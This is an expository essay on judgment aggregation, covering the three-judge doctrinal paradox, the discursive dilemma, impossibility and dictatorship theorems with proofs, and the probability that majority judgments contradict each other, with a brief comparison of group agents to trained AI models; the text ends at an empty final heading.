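# Judgment aggregation and the incoherence of group agents: firms, states and trained AI models

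## Group agents and the three-judge court

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no verdicts on several linked questions into verdicts of its own. Courts, company boards, promotions committees, political parties and governments all face this task. The subject draws on economics, philosophy, law, political science and computer science, and it grew out of a problem with majority voting. When the questions are logically connected, a group that votes on each one can contradict itself even though every member is consistent. Theorists have since proved that a whole class of voting rules, of which majority voting is the most familiar, has the same problem.

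Inconsistency is a more serious problem for a committee when it has to act on its decisions. This is why philosophers who think of organised groups as agents are so interested in how voting rules combine individual judgments.

### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is an organised group with its own representations, its own goals and the capacity to act on them. The philosopher Christian List developed this account with Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an agent as something that has states encoding how things are, has states encoding how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings in line with both. In a person, the first are beliefs and the second are desires or goals. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Animals and robots can meet these conditions, and List thinks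 that firms, courts, universities, churches and even whole states can too.

Many groups act together without being agents. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain and rescue a drowning child. Nothing in how the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess at the plan they would have come up with. A corporation or a church has procedures for working out what to do as circumstances change, so there is usually a fact of the matter, though sometimes a vague one, about how it would respond. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility and treats it as the minimum that agency requires.

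For List, an organisation counts as an agent so long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does, even if its members disagree for years about its direction.

An agent acts on its representations, so they have to be consistent enough to act on. Suppose the law makes anyone who breaks a valid contract liable, and a court holds that a contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant owes nothing. Whoever has to carry out the ruling can derive from it both an order to pay and an order not to pay. People also hold contradictory beliefs and mostly get by, but Pettit worries about a group that mechanically lets the vote count on each issue fix its attitudes. Such a group could not resolve the contradiction, even if it caused trouble or someone pointed it out.

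The questions may come up months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to reduce spending on everything else. Each vote may be sensible on its own, but if the members vote against the reductions, the party can pay for its programme only by borrowing. Any group that pursues a purpose over time faces this problem, because its earlier judgments are on record and bear on the next one.

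### Judgments, credences and preferences

In this literature, a judgment is a yes-or-no verdict on a proposition, without degrees of confidence. A person who judges that rain is 70 per cent likely is saying yes to a proposition about likelihood. List and Pettit set aside the separate problem of combining people's degrees of confidence.

Judgments also differ from preferences. In *Unpacking the Court*, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) illustrated the difference with an example about food. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken and neither has a reason to reconsider. But if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to check. Kornhauser and Sager thought that judges on a court are likewise trying to get an answer right, and that their votes matter as evidence about that answer.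 Incoherence is therefore a more serious problem for a group that claims to have found something out than for one that merely adds up tastes.

### The court

The standard example is a civil suit for breach of contract before three judges. Under the legal doctrine, simplified here, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, on which a group must judge. Here it has six members: the contract was valid, the defendant breached it, the defendant is liable, and the negations of these three. A judgment set is the set of all propositions on the agenda that one person or the group accepts. It is complete if it includes one proposition from each proposition-negation pair, and consistent if all its propositions can be true together, given the doctrine. Only four judgment sets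 are both complete and consistent, because there are four ways to judge the two premises and the doctrine then determines liability.

A profile is a list of judgment sets, one for each member. Suppose that the judges arrive at this one:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

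Combining the three judges' rows into a single row for the court requires an aggregation rule, a function that assigns one group judgment set to each admissible profile. Majority voting on each proposition is one such rule. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) gives several others, including unanimity and dictatorship. Under a dictatorship, the group's judgment set is always that of one fixed member. This is a poor way to run a court, but it guarantees consistency if the dictator is consistent.

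Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments even when each judge is consistent. Judges 1 and 2 find that the contract was valid, judges 1 and 3 find that the defendant breached it, and judges 2 and 3 find that the defendant is not liable. The court therefore accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Its judgment set is not one of the four that a consistent judge could hold.

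No judge has reasoned badly. According to List and Pettit, the problem arises because a different pair of judges forms the majority on each premise, and only Judge 1 belongs to both pairs. Each premise can have majority support in a group even when hardly any member supports them all.

A group's majority-approved premises can commit it to a decision that none of its members supports. List and Pettit give the case of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot bear the loss. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so a group that followed its premises would make the sacrifice, even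 though all three employees vote against it.

### Two problems in one table

Writers often use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" as synonyms. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin objects to this in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (2012), arguing that the court's table contains two distinct problems and that it matters which one a theory is meant to solve.

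In the doctrinal paradox, two voting procedures produce opposite verdicts from the same judges' opinions and the same law. If the court votes on each issue and lets the doctrine settle the verdict (a premise-based rule), it finds the defendant liable. If it counts the judges' votes on the verdict itself (a conclusion-based rule), it finds the defendant not liable. Mongin explains that voting on the verdict respects what each judge would have decided alone, while voting on the issues gives the court's decision the kind of reasons that the law recognises. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) thought that neither procedure was always better, and wanted appellate courts to face the paradox openly when it came up and choose a method deliberately.

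The discursive dilemma is the fact that majority votes on linked propositions can be inconsistent with one another, as in the bottom row of the table, even when each voter is consistent. It can arise without any legal doctrine and without dividing the propositions into premises and a conclusion. List gives the example of a government whose members vote on three propositions: that the country can afford a budget deficit; that if it can afford one, it should spend more on health care; and that it should spend more on health care. A third of the members accept all three, another third accept only the first, and the remaining third accept only the second. Two thirds therefore hold that the deficit is affordable, two thirds hold that the country should spend more on health care if it can afford a deficit, and two thirds reject spending more on health care. These majority judgments are inconsistent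 by ordinary logic alone, whereas in the court case contract law linked the propositions.

The discursive dilemma is more useful than the doctrinal paradox for a theory of group agents, because an agent needs a whole set of coherent attitudes. A court that adopts the conclusion-based rule resolves the doctrinal paradox in the sense that the rule settles which verdict stands. But the court then has no collective view on whether there was a contract or a breach, and so has no reasons of its own for the verdict.

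The broader framing loses something about how courts use legal doctrine. In their 2002 reconstruction of the case, List and Pettit treated the doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to accept or reject by majority. Mongin doubts that a doctrine should be put to a vote alongside the facts of the case, and questions whether it is a proposition at all, since it looks more like a rule or a command. This objection matters for understanding courts but is less serious for the general theory, which can also leave the doctrine off the agenda and treat it as a fixed constraint on which judgments count as consistent. The six-member agenda above does this.

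Not every clash between reasons and outcomes is a problem. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, and Jane cares about the distance. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. If the friends voted on their reasons, they would choose quality as the criterion, judge the rib restaurant better, and eat ribs. But Patricia prefers the bistro for its food and Jane prefers it because it is closer, so two of the three want to go there, and they obviously should. The votes have the form of a paradox, but this doesn't matter because the friends are adding up preferences and don't have to justify their choice to anyone.

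### Where the problem came from

Part of the idea dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mongin points out that Condorcet described this result as an inconsistent system of propositions, which is close to the language of judgment aggregation. In 1952 the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud extended Condorcet's analysis from preferences to opinions of every kind. List and Pettit did not know of Guilbaud's work when they developed their theory.

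The legal version goes back at least to 1921, when Roberto Vacca observed that voting on premises and voting on conclusions can yield opposite results. List credits the legal philosopher Horacio Spector with bringing the observation to light in 2009. In *The forgotten Roberto Vacca*, Spector (2013) could establish little more than that Vacca was a lawyer from Genoa with philosophical interests and, apparently, no university post.

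The modern literature begins with a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager, which distinguished "judgment aggregation" from "preference aggregation". About a page before its conclusion, the article describes a criminal appeal, not the contract case that later surveys often attribute to it. The defendant offers two grounds for reversing the conviction, a coerced confession and discrimination in picking the jury. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the panel votes ground by ground, each ground fails two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager called this outcome paradoxical and found it unjust, but conceded that settling each issue separately might make the law more coherent over time.

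In the same article, Kornhauser and Sager argue at length that a court made up of consistent judges will itself be consistent. This does not conflict with the later theory, because by "consistent" they meant only that the court would decide the same kind of case the same way each time. They used "coherence" to describe whether decisions on different kinds of case fit together under one set of principles. They were much less hopeful about coherence, because three judges with coherent views can produce a body of law that no coherent view would support.

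The term "doctrinal paradox" first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, and the contract case followed in the 1993 article with Sager. Pettit renamed the problem in 2001. Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, credits him with extending it beyond the courts to any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion, such as an expert committee or a political assembly, and with shifting attention from the clash of procedures to the contradiction in what the group accepts. The second change made a general theory possible. In 2002 List and Pettit proved the first impossibility theorem.

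Pettit's wider range of cases raises the question of how much of the disunity of real organisations judgment aggregation explains. Firms and states often fail to act on one coherent goal. A ministry undercuts a policy that another ministry is funding, or a company announces a strategy and funds its opposite. As with the three judges, the cause may be that no reasonable way of combining the members' views could make the organisation coherent. But a court votes formally on a fixed list of questions, while much of what happens inside a firm is a manager's instruction. The members of a firm or a state may also simply want different things, which could cause disunity even without an aggregation problem.

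The other question concerns a single trained AI model. List argues that group agents and AI systems are alike in being non-human agents with goals, and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. He compares the two as finished agents, seen from outside, whereas the impossibility theorems apply to several parties, each with a consistent set of judgments, and a rule that combines those judgments proposition by proposition. A trained model can contradict itself, but whether it does so for the same reason as the court depends on whether anything inside the model, or in the way people train it and collect its answers, corresponds to the judges and to the vote.

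## The impossibility theorem, its proof and its reach

A court that contradicts itself under majority voting might hope to do better with another rule. It could require two thirds of the votes, say, or unanimity. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a large class of such rules fails as well. They considered any agenda that contains two unconnected propositions, *p* and *q*, the compound proposition "*p* and *q*", and the negations of all three. (An "or" or an "if ... then" would do as well as the "and".) On such an agenda, no aggregation rule meets all four of these conditions:

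- Universal domain: the rule accepts every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgment set is always consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: swapping members' judgment sets never changes the group's result.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and the rule applies the same criterion to every proposition.

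Majority voting in a group with an odd number of members meets three of these conditions but only part of the remaining one, because its results are always complete but not always consistent.

List and Pettit thought universal domain was difficult to dispute, since a rule is hardly satisfactory if it works only when the members disagree in convenient ways. Anonymity only requires treating the members equally. Systematicity is the questionable condition, and List and Pettit conceded in a note that it is demanding. It requires a group to treat a charge and its denial alike, so a court that presumes innocence unless every judge votes to convict violates it.

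### The proof for *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*"

Suppose that a rule meets all four conditions. By systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, not on its content. By anonymity, only the number of those people matters. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. The proof then needs only a profile for which this is impossible.

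The half of the proof that covers an even number of members, *n*, is simple because it needs only a tie. Suppose half the members accept *p* and the other half accept not-*p*. The two propositions then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. If it accepts both, it is inconsistent, and if it accepts neither, its judgment set is incomplete.

Ties can't occur when *n* is odd, and here the connection between the propositions does the work. Let the members divide as follows:

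| Number of members | *p* | *q* | "*p* and *q*" | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*n* − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| (*n* − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Supporters** | **(*n* + 1)/2** | **(*n* + 1)/2** | **(*n* − 1)/2** | **(*n* + 1)/2** |

Every member is consistent, and *p*, *q* and "not both" have the same number of supporters. So the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it holds that *p*, that *q*, and that they are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must, by completeness, accept their negations, which are not-*p*, not-*q* and "*p* and *q*", and these are also contradictory.

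With three members, the fourth row is empty and the table is the same as the one for the three judges. The proof doesn't use a voting threshold, so changing the threshold doesn't help. With five members and a two-thirds rule, acceptance requires four supporters. The propositions *p*, *q* and "not both" have three each, so the group accepts none of them. Only two members accept not-*p*, so the group doesn't accept that either. It avoids contradiction only by having no view on whether *p*.

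The theorem is a claim about rules rather than particular groups. Every rule that treats members and propositions in the way described produces contradictory or incomplete group judgments for at least one profile. The same rule may still work for every profile that a particular group ever produces. If the three judges agreed about the contract and the breach, for example, majority voting would give the court their shared and consistent view. List and Pettit wrote that such procedures are bound to fail "in some cases", and how common those cases are is a separate, statistical question.

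Assuming that every member is perfectly consistent and has an opinion on everything makes the theorem stronger, even though few real people meet this assumption. A rule that must also work for members who don't meet it must still work for those who do, and the theorem shows that it can't.

### From systematicity to independence

Anonymity and systematicity are strong requirements together, so theorists soon tried weaker conditions. List reports in his survey that Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that dropping anonymity barely helps, because dictatorships are the only rules that meet the other three conditions on the same agendas.

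Systematicity can be weakened to independence, which keeps only the first half of the condition, that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition. The criterion may then vary between propositions, so a court could demand unanimity to find a valid contract and a bare majority to find a breach. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, finds little to say for systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it. Independence has a better defence, because without it whoever sets the agenda could change the group's verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others.

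Once independence replaces systematicity, the contract case has a consistent solution. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, describe a rule under which the group accepts *p*, *q* or "*p* and *q*" only if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepts the negation. The rule never produces a contradiction, because all the judges accept liability exactly when all of them accept both the contract and the breach. But it lets any one judge veto any positive finding. Two of the three judges think that the contract was valid and two think that the defendant breached it, yet the court finds that there was no valid contract, no breach and no liability.

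Dokow and Holzman add a modest condition, unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt any judgment set that all its members hold. They report that every rule meeting this condition and independence on the contract agenda has the form just described, except that the veto may belong to only some of the members. Theorists call such rules oligarchic, and an oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. Some rule other than dictatorship also meets both conditions whenever a case has two free premises and a conclusion that depends on them, as standard versions of the doctrinal paradox do. Dokow and Holzman suspect that this is why List and Pettit had to assume something as strong as systematicity.

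So with independence in place of systematicity, everything turns on how tightly logic ties the propositions on the agenda together.

### Three properties of agendas

An agenda is non-simple if it contains three or more propositions that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent when any one is dropped. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set. A simple agenda can also have logical connections, but only between pairs of propositions. For example, a central bank's board might judge whether inflation will exceed 2 per cent and whether it will exceed 4 per cent. The only inconsistency is to say yes to 4 and no to 2, and majority voting avoids it because everyone who accepts the higher figure also accepts the lower one.

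Three is the critical number because majority voting by consistent judges can produce an inconsistency among three propositions but not between two. With three judges, each proposition the court accepts has at most one dissenter. Two accepted propositions have at most two dissenters between them, so at least one judge accepts both, and since that judge is consistent, the two propositions are consistent with each other. Three accepted propositions can each have a different dissenter, in which case no judge accepts all three and the judges' individual consistency doesn't guarantee that the set is consistent.

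Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, turn this reasoning into an exact test for rules that set a fixed quota of votes for each proposition. A minimally inconsistent set of propositions is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. The rule is safe if and only if, for every such set, the largest numbers of dissenters that each proposition could have and still pass add up to less than *n*.

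In the contract case, the veto rule is the only quota rule that passes the test. Let *v*, *b* and *l* be the numbers of votes needed to find a valid contract, a breach and liability. A finding of no liability then needs *n* + 1 − *l* votes, so that exactly one of the two verdicts passes, and it can have up to *l* − 1 dissenters. For the set "valid contract, breach, not liable", the test requires (*n* − *v*) + (*n* − *b*) + (*l* − 1) < *n*, which simplifies to *v* + *b* ≥ *n* + *l*. For the pair "liable, no breach", it requires *b* ≤ *l*. Together these give *v* ≥ *n*, so only a unanimous court can find a valid contract. The same argument with the premises swapped shows that finding a breach also requires unanimity, and so does finding liability, because it needs at least as many votes as either premise.

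An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are replaced by their negations. The court's agenda has this property because "valid contract, breach, not liable" is inconsistent, but "no valid contract, no breach, not liable" is consistent. Nearly every agenda of interest has the property, and the exceptions are unusual. Suppose a committee of inquiry must judge whether Anna attended a meeting, whether Ben attended it, and whether Anna attended if and only if Ben did. A member's answers are consistent exactly when the member accepts one or all three of these propositions, which is an odd number. Changing two answers cannot turn an even number of acceptances into an odd one, so it can never make an inconsistent set consistent.

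Agendas of this kind allow a committee with an odd number of members to use a parity rule, which accepts a proposition exactly when an odd number of members accept it. The committee's judgments will then always be consistent, and the rule treats all members and all propositions alike. But the rule is absurd, because in a committee of three, one supporter carries a proposition and a second defeats it. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive", and show that it exists only for agendas whose propositions can be expressed using only "not" and "if and only if".

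The third property, total blockedness, depends on conditional entailment. A proposition p conditionally entails q if p entails q together with other propositions on the agenda, and those other propositions don't entail q by themselves. For example, the validity of the contract conditionally entails liability, given a breach. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, including from each proposition to its own negation.

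Some of these chains don't exist on the court's agenda, because a negative finding, such as "no breach", leads only to other negative findings. Adding one more proposition is enough to change this. Suppose that a university department promotes a lecturer if and only if the lecturer is good at both research and teaching, and renews the lecturer's contract if and only if the lecturer is good at at least one of them. Now "not a good researcher" conditionally entails "good teacher", given that the contract deserves renewal. "Good teacher" conditionally entails "promote", given good research, and "promote" entails "good researcher", the opposite of the finding that began the chain. The extra assumptions change from step to step, so nobody could use the chain as an argument, but it connects the propositions closely enough for the proof below. Dokow and Holzman use the same logical structure, *p*,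 *q*, "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*", to show how a fourth proposition turns a possibility into an impossibility.

Mongin points out that the court's agenda also becomes totally blocked if the judges vote on the legal doctrine along with the facts. The court then can't fall back on the veto rule, as it could if the doctrine were fixed and the agenda not totally blocked. His doubts about putting the law to a vote therefore bear on the mathematics as well as on how courts work.

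### Why only a dictator remains

If an agenda is both totally blocked and even-number-negatable, any rule that meets universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation must be a dictatorship. List sets out a five-step proof adapted from *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2007), which the department's agenda can illustrate.

A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. By independence, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, so a list of the winning coalitions for each proposition describes the rule completely. Each step of the proof restricts what these lists can contain. The proof repeatedly uses the fact that whoever rejects a proposition accepts its negation, and that the group must accept exactly one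 of the two.

The first step is to show that if one proposition conditionally entails another, every coalition that wins for the former also wins for the latter. Suppose that coalition *C* wins for "good researcher", and consider a profile in which everyone accepts "good teacher", the members of *C* accept "good researcher" and "promote", and the others reject both. The group accepts "good teacher" because everyone does, and "good researcher" because *C* wins. To be consistent and complete, it must then accept "promote". Only the members of *C* accept "promote", so *C* wins for that proposition too.

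The second step of the proof shows that all propositions have the same winning coalitions. On a totally blocked agenda, chains of conditional entailment lead from each proposition to every other, and a coalition that is winning for one proposition in a chain is also winning for the next. The rule therefore applies the same criterion to every proposition. This is systematicity, a stronger condition than the independence that the theorem assumes.

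Step 3 shows that adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning. Let *C* be a winning coalition and *D* a larger set that contains it. Suppose everyone rejects promotion. The members of *C* accept "good researcher" and reject "good teacher", the members of *D* outside *C* reject both, and everyone else accepts only "good teacher". The second group's position is possible because the agenda is even-number-negatable, which here means that negating the first two propositions in the inconsistent set "good researcher, good teacher, don't promote" makes the set consistent. The department now accepts "good researcher", since *C* wins, and rejects promotion, since everyone does. It must then accept "not a good teacher". The supporters of that proposition are exactly the members of *D*, so *D* wins.

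Step 4: the members that two winning coalitions have in common are themselves a winning coalition. Let *C* and *D* now be any two winning coalitions, and let the members judge like this:

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Promote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both *C* and *D* | yes | yes | yes |
| Members of *C* only | yes | no | no |
| Everyone else | no | yes | no |

Exactly the members of *C* accept "good researcher", so the group accepts it. Everyone in *D* accepts "good teacher", perhaps along with some others, so by Step 3 the group accepts that too. The group must therefore accept promotion, which only the people who belong to both *C* and *D* support, so their support alone is enough.

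This is the three judges' table again, with coalitions in place of judges. If judges 1 and 2 can together get any proposition accepted, and so can judges 1 and 3, then consistency requires that judge 1 can do so alone. Under majority voting, each pair has that power but judge 1 alone does not, so the court contradicts itself.

Step 5 shows that some member is a dictator. By repeated use of Step 4, the members common to all winning coalitions form a winning coalition. This coalition can't be empty, because the whole group wins by unanimity preservation, and a coalition and its complement can't both win. So at least one person belongs to every winning coalition. Any set that contains this person wins, because otherwise its complement, which lacks this person, would win. Every other set loses, so the group always judges as this person does.

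### Four characterisation results

The proof also makes it clear what each assumption is for. Monotonicity is the condition that additional support for a proposition never turns the group against it. If one requires monotonicity from the start, Step 3 is immediate, and the agenda no longer has to be even-number-negatable. If one requires systematicity, every proposition has the same winning coalitions by assumption, and there is no need for the chains of conditional entailment. A non-simple agenda is then enough. These two choices generate four theorems, all of which assume universal domain and collective rationality:

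| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman; in one direction also Dietrich and List |
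| Totally blocked | Independence, monotonicity, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one fixed member's judgments. It appears in only one row because the conditions in the other rows exclude it. It is also rarely consistent. For example, if the member accepts the contract but denies the breach and the liability, the group must deny the contract but accept the breach and the liability.

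Each row holds in both directions for groups of three or more. If the agenda has the property in the left-hand column, only the listed rules meet the conditions. If it lacks the property, some other rule meets them too. Such results, called characterisations, are more informative than the 2002 theorem, which proved an impossibility for certain agendas but didn't determine exactly which agendas lead to one. Dietrich and List value their theorems more for showing which conditions a group has to relax to make consistent aggregation possible than for showing that it is impossible.

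The other rule may still be one that nobody wants. Nehring and Puppe warn that an agenda that isn't totally blocked may leave only rules that are "almost dictatorial", with one member deciding some questions and another deciding the rest. Mongin similarly complains that, although the theorems guarantee that a non-dictatorial rule exists when an agenda condition fails, we can't infer from them what the rule looks like.

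Exempting conclusions from independence does not always avoid the impossibility either. Mongin describes a theorem that he and Dietrich published in 2010 about groups that distinguish premises from conclusions. It requires independence only for the premises, but unanimity preservation for every proposition. If the agenda links the premises closely enough, one member's judgments on them always become the group's.

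In the contract case, majority voting on the premises can never overturn a unanimous verdict of no liability if the law is fixed. If every judge rejects liability, every judge rejects the contract or the breach, so there aren't enough yes votes for a majority on both. With three premises, majority voting can overturn a unanimous verdict, as it did for the employees who all opposed paying for the guard against electrocution.

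### Modal judgments and numbers

In the agendas so far, words such as "and", "or" and "if" connect the propositions. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, asked whether dictatorship is still unavoidable when a group judges only what must or may be the case. In one version, they build the whole agenda from a single factual proposition by putting "necessarily" in front of it once, twice, three times and so on. In modal logic, "necessarily *p*" is true at a possible world if *p* is true at every world accessible from it. Nagai and Ono arrange most of their worlds in a ring so that each further "necessarily" moves a window of worlds along it by a fixed number of places. The resulting statement is true if *p* holds at every world in the window.

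These windows overlap, and the overlaps connect the statements logically, as "and" does in the court. Suppose that a window covers four neighbouring worlds. If *p* holds throughout worlds −1 to 2 and throughout worlds 2 to 5, it must hold throughout worlds 0 to 3. Accepting the first two statements and rejecting the third is therefore inconsistent, though any two of these judgments are compatible, so the agenda is non-simple. If the step and the length of the ring have no common factor, and the step is less than a third of the ring, chains of entailment also run all the way round. Although the agenda is built from a single factual proposition, Nagai and Ono prove that only dictatorships then satisfy both unanimity and a condition that treats accepting a statement and accepting its negation symmetrically. That condition is stronger than independence, so their theorem places stronger requirements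 on a rule than Dokow and Holzman's does.

Many groups have to agree on numbers as well as yes-or-no questions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and GDP. The experts all know that GDP is the product of the other two quantities.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
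|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| **Median** | **106 thousand** | **26 million** | **2,900 billion** |
| **Average** | **103 thousand** | **30 million** | **about 3,016 billion** |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their productivity estimate times their employment estimate, but the panel's median productivity times its median employment is 2,756 billion euros, while its median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Much as in the court, this happens because Expert 3 is in the middle on both productivity and employment but has the lowest GDP estimate, and Expert 1 is in the middle on GDP. Averages also fail to match, since average productivity times average employment is 3,090 billion euros and the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

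Dietrich and List prove that the difficulty isn't limited to medians and averages. They call a problem non-simple if some set of values for three or more variables can't all be right together, although any proper subset of them could be. For example, productivity of 100 thousand euros, 30 million workers and a GDP of 2,000 billion euros can't all be right, but any two of them could be. No rule for a non-simple problem can meet all six of their conditions. Four of these carry over from yes-or-no judgments: universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, which here means that the panel's figure for a variable depends only on the experts' figures for that variable.

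The other two conditions are new. Pairwise neutrality applies when a panel splits into two camps, each with its own complete forecast. If the panel adopts one camp's forecast, it must still side with that camp after the two camps swap forecasts. Reinforcement monotonicity requires the panel's forecast to stay the same when an expert switches from their own forecast to the panel's.

The median rule meets all of these conditions except collective rationality. Averaging preserves sums but not products, so the experts' averages would have been consistent if they had forecast exports, domestic sales and the total of the two. But averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity even where it is consistent. Suppose half of a panel estimates a quantity at 10 and the other half at 20, so that the average is 15. If an expert who said 10 changes their estimate to 15, the average rises above 15. This does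 not seem a serious fault in a forecast, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that averaging may still seem plausible.

Dietrich and List have similar doubts about independence. The experts' views on productivity and employment are relevant to GDP, but under independence the panel cannot take them into account when it settles its GDP figure. Dietrich and List find the other four conditions much harder to give up. They argue for keeping independence and reinforcement monotonicity on strategic grounds, because if a rule violates either one, some expert can, for some profile, pull the panel's figure towards a preferred value by misreporting.

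## How often majority judgments contradict each other

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) uses a probability model of the contract case to estimate how often majority voting would lead a group to contradict itself. The model assumes that members form their judgments independently, and that the probability of arriving at any given judgment set is the same for every member.

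List took these assumptions from Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a single yes-or-no question. If each member independently has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. When the group votes on several linked questions, the same assumptions can make it almost certain that the majority's judgments contradict each other.

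### From three judges to a thousand

Suppose the four consistent judgment sets are equally likely. Three judges can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. The court contradicts itself if at least two judges accept the contract, at least two accept the breach, and at most one accepts liability. The two premises therefore need at least four acceptances between them. A judge who accepts liability contributes two of these, and any other judge contributes at most one. The total reaches four only if one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. The judges can fill these roles in six ways, so the chance of a contradiction is 6/64, or about 9.4 per cent.

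In large groups the chance of a contradiction rises towards 25 per cent. When the four judgment sets are equally likely, each member has a one-half chance of accepting that there was a contract and, independently, a one-half chance of accepting that there was a breach. In a group with an odd number of members, each premise therefore has a one-half chance of winning a majority, and the chance that both do is one quarter. The group then contradicts itself unless a majority also accepts liability. With three judges, a majority accepts liability in 10 of the 64 profiles, but in a large group this almost never happens, because only about a quarter of the members accept both premises.

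This 25 per cent limit depends on the four sets being exactly equally likely. A selection of List's calculations shows how much small departures matter (all figures are percentages):

| Accept both premises | Contract only | Breach only | Neither | Chance with 3 members | 31 members | 101 members | 1,001 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
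| 26 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 9.8 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 54.3 | 100 |
| 24 | 27 | 25 | 24 | 9.7 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 | 73.7 | 100 |
| 51 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 12.2 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 26.3 | 0 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 1 | 21.6 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100 |

As the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches 100 per cent if a member has a more than 50 per cent chance of accepting each premise but a less than 50 per cent chance of accepting both. If any of these three chances is on the other side of 50 per cent, the probability of a contradiction approaches zero. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of a large group that holds each judgment set will be close to the probability that a member holds it.

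The limits can be a poor guide to groups of realistic size. In the second row of the table, the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty as the group grows, but it is still only about one third with 101 members. For three judges, the chance is six times the product of the first three probabilities in the row, which is at most 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

List's model also treats the members as interchangeable. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, allow them to differ. In their model, an adversary assigns each member a probability distribution from a permitted set to make a contradiction as likely as possible. The members then draw their judgments independently from these distributions, but the adversary can correlate the members' underlying leanings in any way.

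Liu and Xia prove that, under mild conditions, the highest chance of contradiction the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stays substantial. Which of these happens depends roughly on whether the adversary can make the average of the members' distributions one that produces contradictory majorities. The theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any quotas, including cases that List left open.

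Theory can't establish which distributions of judgments real groups have. Liu and Xia point out that data are scarce because many of the bodies that face these problems, such as courts, decide rarely and handle sensitive matters. Records of courts, parliaments and referendums offer some evidence, but many groups vote in a way that would hide a contradiction, as when a court votes only on liability.

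### Competent members, contradictory groups

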